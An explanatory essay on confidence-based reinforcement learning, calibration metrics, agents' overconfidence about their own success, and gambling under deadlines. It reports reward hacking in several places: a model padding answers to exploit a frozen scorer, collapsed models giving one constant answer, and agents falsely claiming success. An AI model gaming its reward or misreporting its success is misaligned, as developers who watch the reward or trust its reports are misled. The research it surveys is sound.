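Training therefore strengthens the error about 73% of the time. If the wrong answer has a probability of only 0.4, it wins the vote 27% of the time, so training usually helps.

Each update also changes the odds of the next vote.

| Probability of the wrong answer | Chance that it wins a vote of nine |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 27% |
| 0.5 | 50% |
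| 0.6 | 73% |
| 0.7 | 90% |
| 0.8 | 98% |

A few lucky votes early on could let the right answer recover, but at 0.8 that is very unlikely. Once the right answer stops appearing among the samples, training can no longer reward it. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes detecting this stage by tracking how dominant the winning answer is and how often the winner changes.

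Taking more samples makes things worse when the model favours a wrong answer. With 64 samples, the wrong answer at 0.6 wins about 95% of the time. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish between error caused by too few samples and error caused by the model's underlying preference. More samples reduce only the first kind. According to the paper, the second generally can't be identified without outside supervision.

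*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a vote among a model's answers can find the right one even if the model gives it only 30% of the time, provided the wrong answers are scattered. If seven wrong answers have a probability of 10% each, the right one usually wins. Real questions often have many possible wrong answers, which makes this kind of scatter easier to get. Voting becomes risky when the model consistently makes the same mistake.

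He and colleagues work out where repeated updates lead. If one update ran to completion with the winning answer fixed, it would change the odds of that answer to

new odds = old odds × e^(1/β)

where β is the strength of the KL penalty. This has the same form as the update of the system that rereads its own note, so confidence rises whether or not the answer is right. Actual updates go only part of the way, but He and colleagues prove that if the same answer keeps winning and every update raises its probability, that probability approaches 1. Researchers call this *sharpening*, because it strengthens what the model already favours.

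He and colleagues also trained a small model on 25 maths problems, one at a time, with an entropy reward. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the model's first preference, right or wrong. It corrected a wrong answer in two cases and made a right answer wrong in one.

Sharpening can improve accuracy while damaging calibration. Suppose a model faces 100 questions with two possible answers each. On each question, it gives its favoured answer 60% of the time, and that answer is right on 60 of the questions, so its confidence is well calibrated. A single sample is right 52% of the time (60% on 60 questions and 40% on the other 40). If training pushes every favoured answer to certainty, accuracy rises to 60%. But the model now gives 100% confidence to answers that are right only 60% of the time, so it is overconfident by 40 percentage points. If its favoured answers had been right on only 40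 questions, the same training would have lowered accuracy from 48% to 40%.

### Intuitor's gains and its ablation

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, on 7,500 maths problems. The table gives the percentage of tasks the model solved after this training on two maths tests (GSM8K and MATH500) and two programming tests.

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
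|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Known answers | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Most common answer | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Self-certainty (Intuitor) | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

Training on known answers gave slightly better results in maths than training on self-certainty, which carried over better to programming. Training on the most common answer worked almost as well in maths as training on the known one, so correct labels added very little in this experiment.

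The size of the gains also depends on how badly the starting model follows instructions. The 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 rose from 0.2% to 71.1% on GSM8K with Intuitor, but before training it produced repetitive nonsense when prompted as a chatbot. Most of the improvement probably came from learning to answer in a usable form, since the model can't have learnt that much arithmetic from its own confidence.

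*No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence for this because it counts right answers separately from correctly formatted ones. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-3B gave 260 answers that were both right and correctly formatted before training on its own confidence, and 288 after 20 updates. But its total number of right answers, in any format, went from 291 to 289 over those 20 updates, and had fallen to 235 after 40. The early gain came from formatting, and the model's reasoning then got worse.

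Zhao and colleagues ran an ablation, a test that changes one part of a method to find out what it contributes. They compared Intuitor with a version that maximised self-certainty directly. The direct version's accuracy rose and then collapsed, while Intuitor's relative weights kept training stable and gave better results.

Direct optimisation rewards any change that makes the token probabilities more extreme, regardless of the text's content. Intuitor uses self-certainty only to choose which of the sampled answers to reinforce, and an increase shared by all seven answers leaves their weights unchanged. That probably explains the difference in results, though relative weights don't stop confidence from rising. After training with Intuitor, the model was more certain on average, but its self-certainty also separated right answers from wrong ones better than it did after training with known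 answers.

Stability also depended on which model did the scoring. When Zhao and colleagues used a frozen copy of the starting model, the trained model began to exploit it after about 100 updates. It raised its score by adding a second, already solved problem to the end of its answer. Answers became much longer and accuracy collapsed. This didn't happen when the current version of the model did the scoring.

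Zhao and colleagues conclude that scoring with the current model prevents reward hacking. I think their experiments are too short to show that, since a full pass through the 7,500 problems takes only about 59 updates at 128 problems per update. Their original settings also failed immediately on a model with 7 billion parameters, which would solve the assigned problem and then start on an unrelated one. A simpler prompt, a lower learning rate and more samples per problem fixed this.

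### When collapse begins

Zhang and colleagues used the same maths problems, KL penalty and number of problems per update as Intuitor, and one of their models was Qwen2.5-3B. But accuracy generally rose for only about 20 updates, then fell, eventually below its starting level. They sampled eight answers per problem instead of seven, and other settings may also have differed, so it isn't clear why Intuitor's run was more stable.

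He et al. ran much longer tests, mostly with majority votes. They tracked *reward accuracy*, how often the reward matches the one the true answer would give.

| Study | Model | Reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B | Self-certainty and entropy | Accuracy generally fell after about 20 updates |
| He and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Majority vote | Failed by update 40 |
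| He and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Majority vote | Reward accuracy near zero by update 200 |
| He and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Majority vote | Reward accuracy stayed above 80% |

The number of problems per update can differ between studies, so the step counts are only roughly comparable. The last two models are about the same size, but the DeepSeek version had already learnt from worked examples. A similarly prepared version of the Llama model also lasted longer than the original, but eventually collapsed.

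Better training settings delay the collapse. When He and colleagues tuned four settings across five kinds of confidence reward, the model eventually got worse under nearly every combination. Even with the most stable settings they found, it collapsed after about 1,000 updates, or roughly four passes through the problems.

The form of the collapse depends on the reward. If the reward is the probability of the whole answer, the model writes very short answers, because every extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low entropy leads to repetition, since a repeated phrase is easy to predict. When Zhao and colleagues tried an entropy reward on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, it produced the same character for every prompt after a few updates.

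When a majority vote determines the reward, the model can earn full reward by giving the same final answer every time. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), the collapsed model wrote essentially random tokens, followed by a final answer that barely depended on the question. *Co-rewarding* (2025) found a milder case. The model inserted a consistent wrong answer, but its reasoning stayed mostly intact and its scores on programming tests hardly changed. This may be an earlier stage of the same process.

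This kind of collapse is reward hacking as well as certainty amplification, because the reward rises while accuracy falls. A developer who watched only the reward would think the model was steadily improving.

### Why more problems can make it worse

He and colleagues trained a small Qwen model for 600 updates on problem sets of different sizes. The model stayed stable with 128 problems or fewer and collapsed with 512 or more, even though more training data usually makes a model more robust. With 32 problems, its samples soon agreed almost completely, yet it kept earning a high true reward.

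Sharpening one problem at a time can't explain why all the answers should become the same. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation based on the parameters that problems share. In the simplest version of the theory, every problem has two possible answers and every vote uses three samples. If p is the probability of one answer, the average push towards that answer is

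F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

The push is 0 at p = 0.5 and 0.048 at p = 0.6. It peaks at 0.096 when p is about 0.79, then shrinks as the answer becomes certain.

With N problems, the parameters that affect only one problem receive 1/N of the training signal. Other parameters shift every answer in the same direction, such as a general bias towards a certain number, and these receive signals from all N problems. While the problems are undecided, a small shared bias tips more votes its way, and those votes strengthen the bias. This stops once each problem has settled on its own answer, but settling takes longer when there are more problems. In Ding's simulations, collapse began when N passed about

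2.6 / (λ² × ln(0.096 / F))

where λ measures how strongly the shared parameters affect each problem and F is the push at the start. If λ is 0.1 and every favoured answer starts at 60%, the threshold is about 370 problems. If the favoured answers start at 70%, it is about 1,900. Above 79%, the problems resist a shared push, and collapse doesn't occur for any N.

Ding also tested the idea on a small Transformer, the type of network behind language models. Removing the shared direction prevented collapse and restoring it brought the collapse back, which is good evidence for the mechanism, at least in a small network. The theory was much less useful for forecasting, because predictions from the untrained network were right no more often than predicting collapse every time. Rewarding the model for varying its answers across problems only moved the instability to another shared direction, and accuracy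 still suffered.

### The case for sharpening

Defenders of these methods argue that a pretrained model often has more knowledge than its typical answer shows. In their view, if the model can solve a problem but often strays from the solution or follows a less likely path, concentrating probability on its most likely answers will make its output reflect that knowledge.

Zuo and colleagues' results are the strongest support for this. Training on majority votes raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in maths, from 12.9% to 40.2% on problems from AIME 2024, a difficult school competition. The model also improved on other maths tests that it hadn't trained on. Its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 29.1% to 27.7%, as one would expect if the method can only draw out what a model already knows.

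Zuo and colleagues also report that trained models were more accurate than the starting model's majority vote. If training sharpened the model's answers to each question separately, it could not exceed the majority vote's accuracy, which was 60% in the example with 100 questions. But the model uses the same parameters for every question, so training on one can improve its answers to others. He and colleagues tested this by training a model separately on six problems where its highest-scoring answer was mostly wrong. The model became more certain of those errors, but it also began to solve two other problems that it had previously got wrong.

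A larger test used 32 problems on which the majority answer was nearly always wrong, and the model still improved on two maths competitions. It couldn't have learnt correct answers from those rewards. This supports the defenders' claim that the model already had the ability, but it also means a rising test score is poor evidence that the majority votes were right.

The evidence suggests that this training works only when the model's favoured answers are usually right on the kind of problem it will face and the model is unsure enough to have room to improve. Zhang and colleagues found little improvement in models that had already learnt to follow instructions, which started with lower entropy. But models with high entropy also tend to collapse sooner. The maths-specialised Qwen models were an exception and kept improving as their entropy fell, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to their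 stronger knowledge of maths.

Small problem sets are also safer. He and colleagues trained a model on the 40 problems of one maths competition without collapse, whereas training on about 17,000 produced the usual rise and fall. Zuo and colleagues had written that their method could enable "unbounded lifelong learning on large-scale datasets". Several of them also worked on the later study, which found that all such methods eventually stop working when scaled up.

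A short period of confidence training may still help before training with known answers. Zhao and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-3B one pass of confidence training with Intuitor and then one pass with known answers, and the model scored 67.2% on MATH500. Two passes with known answers gave 64.4%, and averaging the two signals in every update gave 63.2%.

Some newer methods try to make the model's own signal safer to train on. *RESTRAIN* (Yu, Su and colleagues, 2026) penalises overconfident answers and problems on which the samples rarely agree, instead of always trusting the most common answer. This should help when the samples are closely split, but it can't identify an error that the model makes consistently. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) makes the general point that consensus gives "no independent guarantee of correctness".

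An outside check can supply new evidence. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a software tool to check answers, which can stop a wrong answer from winning just because it is common. He et al. tried a related approach on a puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target. Solutions are hard to find but easy to check, so they had the model check its own solutions and based the reward on the results. Reward accuracy fell at around update 200, when the model seemed to be exploiting the checker, but then recovered and stayed above 50% while the true reward kept rising. The approach still needed a model that could follow the checking instructions. An instruction-trained model succeeded with both prompts they tried, but the base model with only one.

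## Why language agents misjudge their own success

A model rewarded for its own confidence becomes more confident. But language models also overestimate the quality of their work without such a reward. Developers can ask an agent for the percentage chance that its work is correct, and would like to use that number to decide which work a person should check. This only works if the number is accurate, or at least higher for correct work than for incorrect work.

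### Measuring calibration with ten answers

Suppose a model answers ten questions and states its confidence in each answer.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right answers | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| 60% | 5 | 2 | 40% |

The model's average confidence is 75%, but only half of its answers are right, so it is overconfident by 25 percentage points. Averages can hide errors, because overconfidence in one group can cancel underconfidence in another. If the model had stated 10% instead of 60% for the second group, its average confidence would be 50%, which matches its accuracy, even though its confidence in each group would be off by 30 points.

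The *expected calibration error* (ECE) avoids this by sorting answers into groups with similar confidence and averaging the size of the gaps:

ECE = Σ (group's share of all answers) × |average confidence − share right|

For the answers in the table, this is (0.5 × 0.3) + (0.5 × 0.2) = 0.25. The result depends on how the researcher groups the answers, since putting them all in one group would let errors cancel again.

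The *Brier score* is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It doesn't require grouping the answers. At 90% confidence, the squared gap is 0.01 for a right answer and 0.81 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and the ten answers have a Brier score of 0.305.

*Discrimination* is the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. It is usually measured by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting as half. The example has 25 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in 9 pairs and the same confidence in 12, so the AUROC is (9 + 6)/25 = 0.60, compared with 0.5 for chance.

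A model that stated 50% confidence for all ten answers would have a perfect ECE of 0 but an AUROC of 0.5. Its confidence would match its overall accuracy but wouldn't help identify the five wrong answers.

### Why a right-or-wrong reward makes guessing pay

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked an open model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

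Kalai and colleagues argue that language models learn under the rules of an exam. If a right answer earns 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, even a blind guess at someone's birthday has an expected score of 1/365, which is higher than the score for admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten popular language model tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. An answer that has probability p of being right then has an expected score of

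p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above 0 only when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 90%, a mistake costs 9 points. A model that is 80% sure expects to lose a point by answering, so it should abstain, while one that is 95% sure expects to gain half a point.

This penalty encourages the model to abstain, but it doesn't reward an accurate confidence percentage. The ordinary right-or-wrong reward doesn't either, because a right answer earns 1 whether the model outputs 55% or 99%. Training therefore doesn't correct the percentage, which can drift as a side effect of other changes.

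### A reward for honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added the missing incentive. In their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), the model gives an answer and a confidence q, and earns

reward = outcome − (q − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier score of a single answer.

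To see why honesty is the best policy, let p be the true chance that the answer is right. With probability p the model earns 1 − (1 − q)², and otherwise it earns −q². The average is

p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

Only the last term depends on the stated confidence, q, and it is 0 when q = p. Otherwise, it lowers the average reward by the square of the difference between q and p. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% confidence gives an average reward of 0.36, while stating 100% gives 0.20.

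An honest model whose answer has probability p of being right earns p² on average, so it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. The reward would not guarantee this if it contained only the calibration term, because the model could get a perfect score by deliberately writing a wrong answer and stating 0% confidence.

The *logarithmic score*, another standard measure, also rewards honest confidence, but its penalty has no upper limit. If it replaced the squared gap, an honest model whose best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right would get a higher reward, on average, by giving a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues prove that bounded penalties avoid this problem if the reward for correctness is large enough.

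The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 was trained on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. Some of the necessary paragraphs had been removed, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. The last two columns of the table are averages over six other sets of questions.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy elsewhere | ECE elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
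| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, plus a second model to estimate confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The right-or-wrong reward seems to have improved calibration on HotpotQA, but this is because accuracy rose towards the model's already very high confidence. The model's average stated confidence, inferred from the figures, was about 93% before training and close to 100% afterwards. On the other questions, confidence rose by about the same amount but accuracy hardly changed, so calibration got worse.

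With RLCR, the model reasons about its uncertainty before it gives a number for its confidence. Most of the benefit came from the reward, not this reasoning. When Damani and colleagues prompted the model trained on the right-or-wrong reward to analyse its uncertainty in the same way, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even without the analysis.

An ECE of 0.21 on other questions is still large. On unfamiliar questions, the RLCR model often gave mutually exclusive answers confidence values that added up to more than 100%. In a separate run on maths problems, RLCR reduced the ECE from 0.26 to 0.10. Starting with worked examples of uncertainty analysis reduced it to 0.08, but accuracy on other subjects fell from 50.9% to 43.8%.

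### From GPT-4 to current models

The idea that later training damages calibration goes back at least to 2023, when OpenAI published charts of GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions. Before reinforcement learning, the probabilities GPT-4 gave to the options closely matched how often those options were correct, but the match was much worse afterwards.

Kalai and colleagues explain why the first stage of training tends to produce good calibration. A model learning to predict text has a higher loss when it gives less probability to the text that comes next. If its high probabilities were systematically too high, lowering them all would reduce its loss, so training tends to remove the error. Preference training optimises a different score and doesn't correct such errors.

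The GPT-4 charts are based on token probabilities, which can differ in calibration from the percentages a model states. Damani and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Tian and colleagues in which preference-trained models' stated percentages were better calibrated than their token probabilities.

By 2026 results were more mixed. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions with four options each. Some questions were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Guessing at random and stating 25% confidence gives an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question, who scored 0.105. Five models did worse than random guessing, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was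 the worst at 0.367.

Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question, so overconfidence is not universal. A Brier score measures more than calibration. A model that always states 50% and is right half the time is perfectly calibrated, but it scores 0.25 rather than the ideal 0. A low score therefore partly reflects accuracy and discrimination.

Good results on one test may not carry over to another. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave several newer models a quiz about charts. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had tied for the best score on ConfidenceBench, had an average stated confidence of 97.8% but an accuracy of only 84.3%. GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 were both 97.1% accurate, but GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was 97.9% and Fable 5's was only 89.3%.

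Sánchez also had six models search a folder of financial documents for answers. With irrelevant documents in the folder, the models were right between 67.5% and 80.5% of the time, and he reports that their confidence was the same whether they were right or wrong. The study is small, with 34 chart questions and 41 document questions, and some of its conclusions depend on how he graded the answers.

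### Estimates before, during and after a task

Answering a question takes one judgement, but an agent's success depends on a series of actions. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel et al., 2026) examines how well agents predict their own success on 100 difficult programming tasks. An agent tried to solve each task, and other agents built on the same model estimated its chance of success. One read the task and the existing code before work began, another followed the work in progress, and a third reviewed the finished change. A fourth did the same review with instructions to find bugs first.

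Each cell below gives the average overconfidence in percentage points, followed by the AUROC.

| Model (share of tasks solved) | Before the task | After the task | After a search for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex (35%) | 35; 0.62 | 39; 0.58 | 26; 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (22%) | 77; 0.53 | 55; 0.51 | 40; 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (27%) | 37; 0.64 | 34; 0.55 | 20; 0.64 |

After the task, reviewers built on Gemini estimated a 77% chance of success on average, although the agent succeeded only 22% of the time. Before the task, they had estimated 99%. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed attempts were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful attempts were below 30%.

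For all three models, the agent that had seen only the task was slightly better at telling successes from failures than the ordinary reviewer, who could inspect the finished change. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code reassures the reviewer and distracts it from the difficulty of the task. One agent estimated beforehand that an attempt to add a browser feature had a 45% chance of success, because the solver would have to know an exact setting name without being able to look it up. The reviewer saw sensible code and estimated 82%, but the code failed.

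This advantage could be due to chance. For GPT, the 95% confidence intervals for the AUROC ran from 0.50 to 0.75 before the task and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues say in the preprint that early estimates "tend" to discriminate better, but the abstract on the conference website omits this caution.

Reviewers that searched for bugs were the best calibrated. In one task, an ordinary reviewer estimated an 85% chance that a one-line fix would work. The bug-hunting reviewer traced the new field, found that another function would drop it, and estimated 25%. The fix failed. Bug-hunting reviews cost about $0.52 per task instead of $0.23.

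However, asking for bugs can make a reviewer more negative about everything. GPT's estimates fell by 11 points for successful changes and 12 points for failures, so the search hardly helped it tell them apart. A simple statistical correction of the ordinary reviews, using the known results, reduced GPT's ECE to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug search. Claude's and Gemini's estimates fell more for failures than for successful changes, which suggests they were finding real problems, but these differences were not significant either.

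#### Whether the model has better information than it reports

A model may still have information about whether it succeeded even when its stated confidence has a low AUROC. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, used the internal activity of three small open models to predict agents' success better than methods that used only the models' output. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models hold well-calibrated information about their accuracy, but that the internal signal for accuracy is almost unrelated to the signal for stated confidence. Adjusting the models' internal activity so that stated confidence followed the accuracy signal greatly reduced the calibration error.

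Some of the misjudgement may therefore be a failure to report what the model has already worked out. Agents that falsely claim success to gain reward add to this misreporting. But stated confidence does seem to guide what models do. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered models a series of nine programming contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. Each model could solve about half the tasks. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their stated estimates of success, but those estimates were too high, so many accepted contracts they should have declined. Even after seeing earlier failures, every model expected to succeed more than half the time.

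### Debates that both sides expect to win

It is usually hard to know how confident a model should be. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) avoids this problem by using debates, where only one side can win. Ten models took part in 60 debates on policy questions, and each privately stated its chance of winning after each of three speeches.

The two sides' chances of winning must add up to 100%, so debaters' estimates of their own chances should always average 50%. The average was 72.92% after the opening speeches, before either side had seen the other's arguments. It rose to 77.67% after the second speech and 83.26% after the third. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides ended up putting their own chances at 75% or higher.

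Prasad and Nguyen could not establish who had really won, because their AI judges often disagreed. The judges also favoured the side opposing the motion about 70% of the time. Even if that side really has a 70% chance of winning, the other has a 30% chance, so the average across the two sides is still 50%.

Confidence rose even when two copies of the same model debated each other, so a stronger opponent cannot explain the rise. When the models knew they faced an equal opponent, their confidence rose from 64.1% to 75.2%. When the instructions also said their chance of winning was exactly 50%, their confidence started at 50.0% on average but still rose to 57.1%.

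One possible reason is that a model treats its own latest speech as new evidence that it is winning. Prasad and Nguyen didn't test this directly, but telling models to consider why their opponent might win reduced the rise in their confidence to about 3 points (from 67.0% to 70.1%). The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

### Starting bias or certainty amplification

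To tell certainty amplification from a constant bias, we need to know how confident an agent should be at each step of a task. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) offers a useful standard, which is that confidence should equal the chance that the whole task will succeed, given everything that has happened so far.

If an agent will solve 30 of 100 tasks, its confidence should average 30% at the start, halfway through and at the end. Its confidence should rise on some tasks and fall on others as evidence arrives, but those changes should cancel out. An average that starts above 30% shows bias, and a further rise during the tasks shows amplification.

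*Last Step Matters* (2026) also tests this on long agent tasks. The table compares its averages with those from the debates and from the programming tasks at 25% and 75% of the way through.

| Setting | Earlier confidence | Later confidence | Correct average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, GPT-5.2-Codex | 67% | 47% | 35% |
| Programming, Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 67% | 22% |
| Programming, Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% | 17% | 27% |
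| Long agent tasks, halfway and at the end | 77% | 65% | 31% |
| Debates between different models | 73% | 83% | 50% |
| Debates between copies told they have a 50% chance | 50% | 57% | 50% |

In the programming tasks and the long agent tasks, overconfidence appeared early and then shrank, which is the opposite of amplification. But Kaddour and colleagues found that confidence fell about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed, so the drop did little to distinguish the two. They also found that Claude ended up underconfident.

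The debates show both initial overconfidence and amplification. Of the 33 points of overconfidence at the end of the debates between different models, 23 were there from the start and 10 came later. Where the models knew their chance was 50%, they showed no average bias at the start, so the whole 7-point rise was amplification.

Some programming agents also amplify their certainty. Barkan and colleagues asked ten models to estimate their chance of success after every action on 499 programming tasks, and all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose even on tasks they failed, though more slowly than on tasks they went on to solve. Only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident.

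These results may differ from Kaddour and colleagues' because the two studies asked different questions. Barkan and colleagues asked the working agent about its own chances of success, while Kaddour and colleagues' instructions for judging work in progress included looking for signs of confusion, which may have encouraged doubt. Kaddour and colleagues also used harder tasks and newer models. Nobody has yet tested these explanations separately.

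Amplification can also happen during training. The right-or-wrong reward raised Qwen's confidence on unfamiliar questions from about 93% to nearly 100%, with almost no gain in accuracy. This result comes from one small model, but it fits the definition of amplification better than most results from agents performing tasks, where most of the error is a bias already present in the first estimate.

A developer can correct a steady bias by comparing past estimates with known results, but amplification makes the right correction depend on when the agent gives its estimate. Subtracting 23 points would fix the average at the start of the debates between different models but leave it 10 points too high at the end. Even a perfect correction of this kind leaves the order of the estimates unchanged, so GPT's reviews would still have an AUROC of 0.58, barely better than chance at identifying the code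 that a person should check.

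## What it means for a system to optimise in panic

An agent under threat can choose badly even when it estimates its chances accurately. This panic-driven optimisation is hard to recognise from behaviour alone, because an agent that rushes, takes a huge risk or abandons a half-finished job may be choosing the best action for its objective.

If the office robot leaves a room unfinished and races for its dock, there are at least four possible explanations, and only the last two are faults in how the robot chooses. In *justified urgency*, the battery really is almost empty and the robot is right to hurry. In a *rational gamble near ruin*, every safe option would end in failure, so the robot tries a long shot. In *loss of deliberation*, the low-battery warning made the robot search its options less thoroughly than it should have, and it missed a better plan. In *overcorrection*, the robot once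 ran out of charge and now returns to the dock with the battery half full.

### When a deadline changes the right choice

*How to Gamble If You're In a Hurry* (2011) distinguishes between the goals of reaching a certain sum eventually and reaching it by a fixed time. Its example is a gambler who has 100 units, wants 200, and wins each even-money bet 60% of the time. Betting one unit at a time takes 500 rounds on average. Staking a tenth of the current holdings takes about 45 rounds and succeeds 99.99% of the time. One-unit bets are the safest strategy when there is no time limit, but they cannot succeed within 90 rounds.

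A smaller example shows how the best choice changes as time runs out. An agent has 2 units, needs 4, and wins 60% of its bets. With three bets left, it should bet one unit first, which gives it a 65% chance of success if it plays well afterwards, compared with 60% for betting both units at once. If it still has 2 units with two bets left, it should bet both, because that gives it a 60% chance, compared with 36% for betting one unit first. Someone who saw only the end of the game could mistake this optimal choice for panic.

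### When gambling is the best option left

Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage wrote the classic book on gambling under this kind of threat. Shepp (2009) retells their problem as the story of a debtor in a casino. The mafia will kill him unless he wins enough to repay them, and every bet is unfavourable. He wants the best chance of staying alive.

Suppose an agent has 2 units, needs 8, and wins even-money bets 40% of the time. It plays until it has 8 units or none. Siegrist, in *How to Gamble If You Must*, gives the chance of success with one-unit bets as

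((q/p)^x − 1) / ((q/p)^a − 1)

where p is the chance of winning a bet, q is the chance of losing it, x is the starting sum and a is the target. Here q/p is 1.5, so the chance is (1.5² − 1)/(1.5⁸ − 1), or about 5%. The alternative is *bold play*, in which the agent always stakes everything it has, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. Two wins in a row take it from 2 to 4 to 8, so it succeeds 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time.

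| Strategy | Average total staked | Average final holding | Chance of reaching 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit per bet | 8.0 | 0.41 | 5.1% |
| Two units per bet | 5.1 | 0.98 | 12.3% |
| Bold play | 3.6 | 1.28 | 16.0% |

The agent loses on average 20% of whatever it stakes, so it keeps more by staking less in total. With bold play, the agent makes the largest bets but stakes the least overall, because the game ends quickly. Since the agent always finishes with either 8 or 0, its chance of success is its average final holding divided by 8.

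Dubins and Savage proved that no strategy beats bold play when the chance of winning each bet is below one half. When the bets are favourable, smaller stakes are better. An agent that won 60% of its bets and had no deadline would succeed 58% of the time with one-unit bets and only 36% with bold play. An agent staking everything would look equally desperate in both cases, but it would be making a serious mistake only in the second.

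Even in an unfavourable game, the best bet may not be the biggest one. Schweinsberg (2018), in *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted*, studies a casino that caps the size of each bet. Suppose an agent has 0.49, needs 1 and can stake at most 0.3 at a time. If it stakes 0.3 and loses, it has 0.19, and three wins in a row take it to 0.38, 0.68 and 0.98, just short of the target. If it stakes 0.29 and loses, it has 0.20, and three wins take it to exactly 1. When each win is unlikely enough, staking 0.01 less improves its chances. Schweinsberg proves that for some caps, whatever the chance of winning below one half, there is a starting point from which bold play (always making the largest useful bet) is not the best strategy.

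Bold play leaves the agent with nothing 84% of the time. This risk makes sense for the debtor, who would be no better off with 7 units than with none. A designer who wanted to preserve money would not want this, since an agent that valued each unit equally would keep its 2 units rather than bet. If a company's trading agent gambles this way because its reward counts only whether it met a target, the reward was badly specified.

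### When quitting is cheaper than continuing

A running penalty can make an agent destroy itself for equally sound reasons. Suppose an agent loses 0.1 points per step and has 20 steps left. Catching its prize earns 10 points, but a deliberate crash costs 1 point and ends the task immediately. If p is the chance of the prize and the chase lasts all 20 steps, the average result of continuing is

10p − (20 × 0.1) = 10p − 2

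Crashing gives −1, which is better than continuing whenever p is below 10%. At p = 5%, for example, continuing gives −1.5. The threshold rises with the time remaining. With 50 steps left it is 40%, and with 10 steps or fewer crashing is never better than continuing.

*The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game*, from researcher Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI newsletter, describes a game that went viral in China. Simulated wolves earned 10 points for catching a sheep and lost 1 point for hitting a rock and 0.1 for each second of delay. After 20,000 rounds of training, they were worse at catching sheep and had learnt to run into the rocks. Many Chinese readers saw their own burnout in the wolves.

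One of the game's designers blamed the crashing on too little training, and the wolves did learn to catch sheep with more. This fits the scoring, since an unskilled wolf has little chance of catching a sheep and loses fewer points by crashing, while a skilled wolf has good reason to keep hunting. But a wolf that crashes at once gets little practice at hunting, so more training might not always fix the problem. The story comes from a newsletter's summary of a news article, which is enough to illustrate the mechanism but not to measure how often it occurs.

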